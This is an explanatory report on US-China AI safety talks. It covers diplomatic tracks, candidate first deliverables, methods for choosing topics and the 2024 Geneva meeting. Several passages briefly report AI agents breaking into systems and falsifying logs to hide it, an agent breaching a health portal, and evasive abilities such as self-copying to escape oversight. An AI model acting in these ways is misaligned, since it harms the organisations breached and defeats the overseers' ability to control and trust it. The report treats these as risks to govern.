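# First agreements in AI safety talks between rival powers: how they are chosen and whether the talks last

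## What are AI safety talks between rivals, and what counts as a first deliverable?

AI safety talks between rivals are meetings at which competing governments, or experts from their countries, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers include AI systems that escape their operators' control, criminals who use AI to mount attacks, and military systems that act on a machine's error. The United States and China matter most because they account for most of the world's progress in AI (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Their officials held a first round of formal talks in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"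 dialogue amid AI tensions*).

A *first deliverable* is the first concrete result such a dialogue produces. It might be a joint statement, an agreed glossary, a list of phone numbers or a test that both sides run together. Choosing one is hard because the parties may never achieve a result that is too demanding, but an easier one may not reduce the danger. Organisers therefore look for something *tractable*, meaning achievable soon with the trust, staff and political permission the parties already have.

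### Who attends, and for whom they speak

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks", a term dating from the early 1980s. *Official dialogue*, or track one, is between government representatives such as diplomats, ministers and sometimes heads of state. They usually speak from instructions and can commit the state only as far as their mandate allows. Middle-ranking officials can promise a second meeting, for example, but a promise about nuclear weapons has to come from the country's top leaders.

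*Track 1.5* talks mix private experts with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a set of short interviews from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), explains that officials who are not speaking for their government can go beyond the talking points, float a policy idea as a "trial balloon" and hear how the other side responds. However, participants cannot make commitments on anyone else's behalf. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs such meetings, cites a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons that brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and active officers from 2004 until 2019.

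*Unofficial dialogue*, or track two, brings together scholars, scientists, former officials and company staff, with no serving officials. Participants speak for themselves and can sign statements in their own names, but they cannot guarantee that their governments will consider them. The best-known case in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, participants at the Beijing meeting named "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators, but the list did not bind their governments.

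The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The opening chapter of *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a standard book on the subject, says the term "defies easy definition", and one of USIP's interviewees says ordinary academic exchanges are now often called track two. Talks can also move from one track to another. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, grew out of unofficial conversations that became official negotiations. USIP's contributors think unofficial talks work best when they have some link to policy, such as a participant who briefs officials afterwards. They also see track 1.5 as a useful fallback that lets policymakers keep talking after official talks have broken down.

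### Why rivals would discuss AI safety at all

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two incidents of the kind that Washington and Beijing might want to warn each other about, since AI accidents can cross borders. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested a worse possibility to VOA, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

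The United States and China have something closer to a common enemy in groups that answer to no government and could misuse AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the September 2026 summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) recommends subjects for official talks in particular, including how to keep dangerous capabilities away from such groups and how to test models for those capabilities.

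Rivals could also misread an AI incident. If an American company's AI agent strayed into a Chinese military network, officers in Beijing would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was an accident or an attack, and a wrong guess could start a crisis that neither government wanted. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

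Rivals have cooperated before on the safety of a technology they were competing over. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. But such cooperation requires both sides to believe in the danger, and the United States and China have not always worried about the same AI risks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalled that the Chinese side found American talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract". By May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual hacking abilities, and officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel. Alarm evidently moved the two sides toward talks when argument had not, but it is unclear whether the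 talks will continue once the alarm fades.

### Why rivalry makes it hard

The first obstacle is the dispute over chips. The US restricts sales to Chinese firms of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and at the Geneva meeting the Chinese delegates soon turned the conversation to those restrictions, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. Sullivan attributed this to Beijing seeing any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Americans, in turn, suspect that China will claim to be behind, win concessions and use the time to catch up. Some US policymakers also complain that they have to make concessions just to get a meeting. Another obstacle is the risk of *leakage*, the unintended passing of dangerous know-how, or of facts about one's own capabilities, to the other side. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) shows how easily this could happen. Training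 a model on human ratings makes it easier to steer, which makes it both safer and more useful to a rival's army. Participants can also reveal capabilities by accident, by mentioning which lines of research their country is funding, or on purpose, because they think candour builds trust.

Negotiators usually rely on *compartmentalisation*, which means keeping one subject of talks apart from disputes on other subjects so that a quarrel over one does not stop the other. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal when he put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures,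 according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The Chinese *readout* of the summit (the government's own published account) nevertheless promised greater cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted. The AI talks therefore seem to have stayed separate from the chip dispute that week, but the evidence is weak because Washington had not yet published its own account and a general promise to cooperate is easy to make during a dispute.

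### Four steps, by what each demands

It helps to sort possible first deliverables by what the parties must put in, from the least demanding to the most.

*Shared words* require only agreement on a text. A clear example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed at a summit in Britain. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its warning about risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". A glossary would also count. Two delegations might agree on which Chinese phrase corresponds to "loss of control" and what each side means by it. Signatories can keep their own reading of a declaration and need not hire anyone to carry it out. Even so, China stayed out of the governments' joint statement at the next summit in the series, in Seoul in 2024.

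A *shared routine* takes people and time. For example, each government gives the other the name and number of a duty officer, or the two agree to meet every spring. Somebody has to staff the desk, and that person needs permission to talk to a rival. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for this step in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, which says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The incident channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 is meant to be such a routine. But Arab 48 noted at the time that the White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or what kind of incident would trigger it, so it still counts as shared words.

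*Shared work* requires technical staff on both sides and a willingness to be observed. In a joint test, government testers from two countries would run the same trial on the same model, for instance to see whether it helps a novice break into a computer network, and compare their results. A good test reveals something about the tester, so leakage becomes a practical problem. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. That would be a modest version of shared work, because each side can decide which methods to hand over, whereas a joint test exposes how good each side's testers are.

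*Shared limits* require a government to give something up by accepting a ban or a cap. A cap could, for example, limit the computing power that a company may use to train one model. The one existing example of a shared limit is the November 2024 accord on AI and nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". Accounts differ on how much it forbids. The Los Angeles Times writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, while Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues describe an agreement on preventing AI control over nuclear weapons decisions. An AI program that helped officers sift radar warnings would breach the broader version but could be acceptable under the narrower one.

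That accord also shows that the steps do not have to come in order. Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit before they had any working routine, probably because they gave up little by accepting it. It is hard to imagine either leader wanting to hand the launch decision to a machine. Sorting deliverables by type therefore shows what kind of demand each one makes, but not how hard that demand is to accept. For a limit, that depends on whether the parties wanted to do what it forbids. A ban on something nobody plans to do can be easier to get than a staffed hotline.

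Many steps that stop short of limits are what diplomats have long called *confidence-building measures*. They lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces or technology. The textbook case is advance notice of a missile test, which goes ahead without the neighbour mistaking it for an attack. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has said that talks on advanced AI could themselves serve as a confidence-building measure. Guest and Williams note that governments may also deliberately tell each other about their AI capabilities for this purpose. The same information counts as a leak if it gets out against the government's wishes, for example when a professor lets it slip over dinner.

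### Three meanings of success

People may mean different things when they call a dialogue successful. The most modest meaning is *durability*, which means that the parties keep meeting or resume after a political shock. An outsider can check this by counting meetings. The US-China nuclear dialogue that NTI describes did well by this standard, with about fifteen years of sessions. NTI credits it with frank exchanges and trust, but these are not evidence that either country handled its weapons differently.

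A second meaning is that *the channel is used in a crisis*, which requires one side to send a warning and the other to answer. This is hard to judge from the record, because a channel that has never been used may be useless or may never have been needed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If he is right, fear of leaks could weaken a channel long before any emergency occurs.

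The most demanding meaning is that *behaviour changes*. A government or company does something it would not otherwise have done, such as testing a model for longer before release or keeping an AI system out of a weapon. It is difficult to know what would have happened without the agreement. If neither leader ever meant to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, both sides could honour their 2024 accord for decades without it changing any decision.

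The experts VOA consulted before the November 2026 meeting had different standards for a first deliverable. Some thought an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough, since it would show that the two governments were serious about keeping the channel open. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also wanted to start modestly, with a conversation about risk, but he wanted it to cover what each country could do within its own system to reduce the danger. This suggests a standard based at least partly on how the countries behave.

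Talks can continue even if their emergency channel fails the one time it is needed and companies don't change how they test AI, as an invented case shows. Norland and Estria, two rival states, begin annual talks on AI accidents and exchange the numbers of two duty officers. In the third year their navies collide and the spring meeting is cancelled, but the talks resume by autumn. In the fourth year an AI agent from a Norland company gets into the computers of Estria's largest port and stops the cranes for two days. Estria's duty officer calls the number, but the man who answers has no authority to confirm anything and never calls back as promised. Estria learns what happened from a newspaper. No company in either country changes how it tests its agents. The fifth annual meeting still opens on schedule, with a joint statement welcoming the progress so far.

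## How can rivals find subjects that both can discuss?

People planning a US-China meeting on AI have dozens of possible subjects and perhaps two days to discuss them. Since 2024, researchers in both countries have published ways to narrow the list, which can lead to different choices. One is to look for worries that both sides have already put in writing, and another is to exclude any subject that would give away secrets. Chinese researchers have mostly sorted subjects by how much strain the political relationship can bear.

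### Looking for worries that both sides have written down

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish alongside new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what governments and companies tell people at home, rather than foreigners, about AI.

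Researchers who could read both languages then went through the documents line by line and tagged each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI. They took the tags from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. AGORA's categories are meant for whole documents, so the team adapted them to fit single passages, which could carry several tags. They also added categories for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for using AI to improve safety. They collected 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

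The team then compared the two countries' documents on each subject. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Two authors graded each subject separately and then discussed their disagreements. The team didn't measure how consistently different readers tagged the same passage, so it is hard to know how much the grades depend on who read the documents.

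Only two risks showed strong overlap: unreliable systems and users not getting enough information about the systems they deal with. Overlap was also strong on two ways of governing AI, which were using AI for safety purposes, such as finding flaws in software, and bringing companies, academics and officials together to discuss the rules. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, poor explainability and systems that fail in unusual conditions. It was also moderate on most kinds of testing and outside auditing, and on licensing and watermarking. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, but the team also found little agreement on legal liability, risk assessments or what developers should disclose.

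Rivals can still disagree widely about a subject with a moderate grade. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated chemical and biological weapons as a question of how much an AI system helps an attacker, beyond what the attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked academy that tests AI models also checked for hazardous chemicals, but it listed them under "content security", next to gambling and pornography, and tested whether a model produces forbidden text. Two delegations could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" while having different tests in mind.

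It is also risky to infer from a government's documents that it would be willing to discuss a concern with a rival, because the rival may be part of what worries it. Documents from both countries express concern about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. But an American official who worries about theft is probably worrying partly about China, which makes the subject awkward to raise with Chinese officials. To avoid this problem, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the two governments discuss hackers who work for neither of them.

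The documents are also dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which has since been rescinded. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to newer statements. The Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, covering cyberattacks, malicious use and the testing of advanced models. In July President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. If someone repeated the coding exercise on these texts, dangerous capabilities might well move up a grade.

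Siddiqui and colleagues suggested a forum for each subject rather than simply recommending the subjects with the most overlap. They wanted governments to discuss dangerous capabilities, for instance, even though the overlap there was only moderate. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies, and they thought unofficial dialogues could take on newer ideas such as registering powerful models. This makes sense, since only governments can make decisions about national security, and they don't need a summit to agree that AI should be reliable.

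### Ruling out subjects that give too much away

Guest and Williams designed a method for choosing subjects for unofficial dialogues, which begins with the danger of leakage. They consider a subject low-risk if people can discuss it without revealing either unpublished technical details that could help a rival build more powerful AI or unpublished information about how powerful their own country's AI already is.

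Rivals can discuss many subjects. They can compare how their countries regulate AI, for example whether one regulator or several should be in charge. They can debate which red lines developers should never cross, or go through published research on models that deceive their users. They can also discuss some technical work, such as methods for noticing when an AI system is behaving oddly, because these methods do little to make the system more powerful.

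Other subjects, such as which AI dangers regulators should deal with first, are riskier than they sound. If the American delegates keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that an American company has seen something alarming in an unreleased model. The same can happen if a delegate mentions that a company back home has started testing for a particular danger, since companies don't usually test for things they think their models could never do.

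The method is most useful for testing, because Guest and Williams separate two kinds of dangerous ability. *Offensive* abilities, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon, help someone attack. *Evasive* abilities would help an AI system escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself onto a server that its developer doesn't control. To find out the most a model can do, testers often push it towards the dangerous behaviour with carefully worded requests or extra training, so explaining how to run the test partly explains how to get the ability. This is a serious problem with bioweapons, but it is harder to see how a rival could turn an AI system that escapes its own operators into a weapon. Guest and Williams would therefore share tests for evasive abilities more readily, though they accept that some of these tests could also help a rival build better AI agents.

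*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar worry to joint research. Cooperation could speed up AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper rates four areas of research against these risks. The first is verification, which means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The others are protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software tools) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

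| Area of research | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

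Protocols are the best subject because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification is also a good subject because the two sides can agree in advance on what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The main worry is that a rival who helps design the checking system could build in a secret way to cheat it.

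Evaluations are a less suitable subject for the reason Guest and Williams give. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This helps testers see the model's best performance, but it also makes the model better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they measure only risk, not how much good cooperation in each area would do. The low rating for verification applies to research on checking methods, so it doesn't mean either government would let the other's inspectors into a data centre. A single row covers evaluations for everything from bioweapons to biased answers, although the authors say that testing for bias reveals little. Guest and Williams' distinction between offensive and evasive abilities is probably more useful for planning a meeting.

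### What Chinese researchers would put on the agenda

Chinese proposals focus more on politics. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at Tsinghua, published a list of possible topics in January 2024, soon after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated it as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Wang and Zhu expected more agreement on "non-traditional" security, which covers threats such as crime and terrorism, than on military matters. They suggested that the two countries draft a common text of basic principles, since both want humans to control machines and oppose AI products that discriminate by nationality or religion. They also proposed comparing domestic rules, sharing ways to spot AI-generated videos, and working together against criminals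 and terrorists.

Wang and Zhu doubted that the major AI powers would soon agree on arms control for AI in strategic decisions, partly because nuclear forces are so sensitive and inspections so difficult. Later that year, Biden and Xi reached their accord on AI and nuclear weapons. It is a statement of principle rather than arms control with inspections, so Wang and Zhu weren't exactly wrong. But anyone who had used their list to rule out nuclear subjects would have missed that year's most notable agreement.

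The list also includes avoiding the "misuse" of export controls, which would bring the chip dispute back into the talks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, takes the opposite view. He argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips, because a government that treats safety as a concession to someone else is unlikely to do it well.

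Sun and Zhang (2024), two other Tsinghua researchers, wrote the commentary *AI* after the first official talks in Geneva. They thought political disputes were crowding out the urgent risks and that the two sides had come with different expectations. They mostly proposed changes to procedure. Unofficial experts, with their governments' approval, would meet first to identify points of agreement, which officials would then take up. Officials would also work through specific scenarios, which Sun and Zhang thought would shift the conversation from bilateral disputes to shared problems. Reliability was one of the subjects they put first, and Siddiqui and colleagues had also found it near the top using a completely different method.

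Other Chinese proposals assume a warmer relationship. In May, Beijing Review (2026) published a law professor's call for regular dialogues on AI safety and for the two countries to recognise each other's standards. Recognition would mean accepting that a product approved in Shenzhen is safe enough for Chicago, which would be difficult for governments that increasingly treat each other's AI products as security threats.

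The most developed Chinese proposal is Xiao's, published on 3 September 2026, about three weeks before the two presidents met in Washington. She borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. She puts misuse by non-state groups first and calls it "perhaps most promising". The two governments could begin with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and perhaps agree on types of infrastructure that should be off limits. Criminals would probably ignore such a list, so it would presumably matter most as a restraint on the governments' own hackers. The second category is malfunctions of advanced AI systems, where a technical working group could meet regularly to compare tests and accident reports. The third is "systemic" risks, by which she means AI's effects on society, such as job losses and harm to children.

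Yet Xiao thinks systemic risks may be the "easiest" area, because they are the least politically sensitive. She doesn't explain how this fits with calling misuse the most promising, but the two judgements are compatible, since what makes cooperation on a subject worthwhile often also makes it sensitive. Job losses are easy to discuss because neither country depends on the other to deal with them. Similarly, if China does nothing about chatbots for children, American children are no worse off. Terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen threaten both countries wherever they are, so each government gains if the other stops them. But stopping them may involve sharing intelligence or test results, which is much harder.

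### Four proposals compared

These methods suggest that a first subject should be a problem both sides already see in roughly the same terms. They should be able to discuss it without revealing much sensitive information, and to keep it separate from the disputes over chips and military power. The people and tools to do the work should exist. These criteria don't measure how much good the result would do, so organisers need to judge that separately.

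The table applies these conditions to four proposals. The ratings are only an illustration, since none of the studies graded these proposals.

| Proposal | Do both sides see the problem in the same terms? | Can they avoid giving much away? | Can they keep it apart from chips and military rivalry? | Do the people and tools exist? | Could it reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary of AI risk terms | Not yet, which is the point | Yes | Mostly | Yes | A little |
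| Contact points for AI incidents | Partly | Yes, until someone calls | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if someone answers |
| Joint test for biological misuse | Partly | Not in its full form | Partly | Partly | Yes, if developers act on the results |
| Cap on computing power for training | No | No | No | Not yet | Possibly a great deal |

A shared *glossary* could prevent confusion. If the two sides had agreed on what "dangerous capability" meant, they would have noticed early on that one was thinking of attacks and the other of forbidden text. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", so that the two countries' records of accidents could be compared. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in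 or a market crash; a duty officer who doesn't know the answer might not pick up the phone.

*Contact points* have the advantage that both governments accepted the idea of an incident channel in September 2026, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xiao had recommended starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies, which could grow into something more formal. Exchanging names reveals almost nothing, but a call might reveal more, because the caller may have to explain which system failed and how. Finding the right people is harder, because a contact point needs both technical expertise and the authority to speak for the country in a crisis. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the most advanced AI work mainly in companies and universities, while those with the authority work in government.

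For a *joint test for biological misuse*, the two governments could first agree on a set of laboratory problems that someone making a pathogen would have to solve. Testers in each country would give the problems to the same AI model and compare how much it helped. Both governments have reason to fear this kind of misuse, but the test carries a high risk of leaking sensitive information. Each side could learn from the choice of problems which steps the other's biologists consider most difficult, and the best ways of questioning the model would be useful to anyone who wanted the answers. Sheehan thinks discussions about testing for dangers like this are "delicate but doable". He would favour techniques that add far more safety than capability, such as a change that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If sharing the details proves too risky, the experts could compare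 their general approach to testing instead.

They could also jointly test whether a model can copy itself to another server. By Guest and Williams' reasoning, this test would be safer to share than one about pathogens. But in 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found much more discussion of self-copying in American documents than in Chinese ones, so at that point the Chinese side had less reason to want this test than the biological one. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and Xi's remarks about human control, may have changed that. If so, a test for self-copying is now probably a better first choice than a biological one.

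Siddiqui and colleagues found some common ground close to a *cap on computing power*. Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and Chinese legal scholars had proposed registering models above a certain size. But reporting a large model is very different from agreeing not to build it. Each government would want proof that the other was complying with a cap, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the technology for checking computing power as "nascent". Inspectors could visit data centres, but they might also learn about the chips and security systems inside.

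The political obstacles are even greater. Sheehan notes that US export controls leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power, so an equal cap would probably hold back American companies first. Beijing could still see it as an attempt to freeze the American lead. Shortly before the November 2026 summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, a cap belongs in unofficial dialogues, where Siddiqui and colleagues would put discussion of computing thresholds.

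### Are the easy subjects worth discussing?

One objection is that the easiest proposals do the least about the danger. A glossary, for example, won't stop anyone from building AI recklessly. This is partly a result of how subjects are chosen, since a rule against secret information also excludes some of the best evidence. Guest and Williams admit that experts would often have more productive discussions if they could describe problems they had seen in unreleased models. Protocols are safe to discuss largely because nobody learns anything that could strengthen their own AI. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects on which two countries agree are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. An organiser who applied every test strictly could be left with subjects such as user transparency, which are easy to discuss but do little about the danger.

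Sheehan says "we have to start somewhere". He wants each country to make its own AI safer for its own reasons and to share what it can. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and concedes that this approach may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous. He also thinks meetings are useful even when nobody signs anything. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has really thought about the problem. That could be true even of a fairly dull subject. An official who can't explain how his country tests whether an AI system is reliable is unlikely to have a good test for bioweapons risks.

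The other common argument for easy subjects is that they build staff and habits. Xiao says both governments still need more people who understand AI and more regular ways to bring in outside experts. Small tasks could give those people a reason to meet before an emergency. This is plausible, but neither Xiao nor Sheehan gives an example of AI talks that started with easy subjects and moved on to hard ones.

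The argument also depends on who does the easy work. Of two equally easy subjects, the better one involves the officials who will be needed later. Talks about protecting children from chatbots would probably involve education officials and internet regulators. They might get on very well, but none of them would be on duty if an AI agent broke into a power grid. The officials who would have to handle such a break-in could instead spend several months agreeing on what counts as an incident. The definition might be only a page long, but they would have got to know one another and argued over which cases deserve a call.

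## What did the first official US-China AI talks produce, and why was there no second round?

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China lasted one day, 14 May 2024, and produced no joint statement. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when Xiao published her proposal in September 2026, the two governments had not held another official AI dialogue in more than two years. The most detailed accounts of what happened come from American participants, so much of this history relies on one side's account.

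### Getting to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023, when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists them as one of three main agreements from that summit, along with reopening contacts between the two militaries and stopping China from exporting the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Rush Doshi, who led the AI negotiations for the Biden White House, later said the Americans had wanted a regular dialogue and an understanding that neither government would connect AI to nuclear command and control. His account is in Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*, a Wall Street Journal report from May 2026.

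The meeting took six months to arrange. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to it when they met in Beijing in April, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024).

Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that on a press call the Friday before the talks, US officials said they weren't seeking any particular deliverables. They ruled out joint research and said their "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation, which meant China shouldn't expect to bargain over chips. One official said the results would influence later rounds, so the Americans evidently expected to meet again. He wouldn't say whether a pledge on nuclear weapons was likely.

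The two governments also announced different agendas. The White House said the delegations would discuss how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and what it was doing about them. China's foreign ministry, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and the last item was broad enough to include chips.

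### Who led the delegations

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

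China sent people from agencies that deal with technology, but it put a diplomat responsible for relations with America in charge. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out soon afterwards that a different foreign ministry department, arms control, handles international negotiations on AI governance. It concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations, much as it sees climate talks, and that AI safety came second. This would help explain why the Chinese delegates turned to export controls so quickly, since chips were among China's largest complaints about American policy and Yang's department dealt with such complaints.

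*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the same mismatch, in which the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Doshi thinks a technical body such as the science ministry should have led the Chinese side. He also blames his own government for accepting the arrangement: "We didn't really hold them to that as much as we should have."

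Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) is more critical of the Americans. It describes the Geneva channel as staffed by generalists and lacking the institutions that can test advanced AI models or have authority over them. But Doshi says the Americans gave the leading roles to people who knew the technology. Both descriptions could be fair, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy but neither ran an agency that tests AI models. They therefore couldn't have offered their counterparts much practical work to do together.

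### Two readouts of one meeting

The US government called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional and constructive", but they differed on which parts of it had mattered.

According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the US delegation stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and that developing countries should share in the benefits. It also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, published by the state broadcaster CGTN as *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It also said Chinese delegates had made clear China's "solemn position" on American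 "restrictions and repression" in AI.

The White House's account left out China's complaint about chips, and the Chinese ministry's account left out the American complaint about misuse. It isn't clear what the Americans meant by "misuse". Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, but on the press call an official had talked about China's use of AI in its armed forces.

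Neither readout names a specific danger that the two sides agreed to work on, and neither mentions bioweapons, systems escaping control or nuclear launches. The closest thing to a shared conclusion is the Chinese readout's statement that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, though neither readout lists them.

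The Americans disagree about why the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry. Center thinks it was a choice. He told NPR, in an interview published as WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), that his counterparts were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan, however, who didn't lead the delegation but dealt with Xi and Wang Yi directly, told the Los Angeles Times that both men seemed convinced of the need to cooperate, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

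Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. But the evidence he gave the Los Angeles Times was that Mythos impressed Chinese technologists in 2026, and their reaction is a poor guide to what diplomats believed two years earlier. Center himself says that Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously than they did in 2024. That fits Sullivan's version a little better, since it suggests that at least some of the indifference was real.

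### How the nuclear statement came about

The idea of keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches predates the Geneva talks. In a speech covered by Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan proposed a global accord barring AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. By the spring of 2024, the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration on the subject. A week after Geneva, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, suggested human control of nuclear launches as a subject for future rounds.

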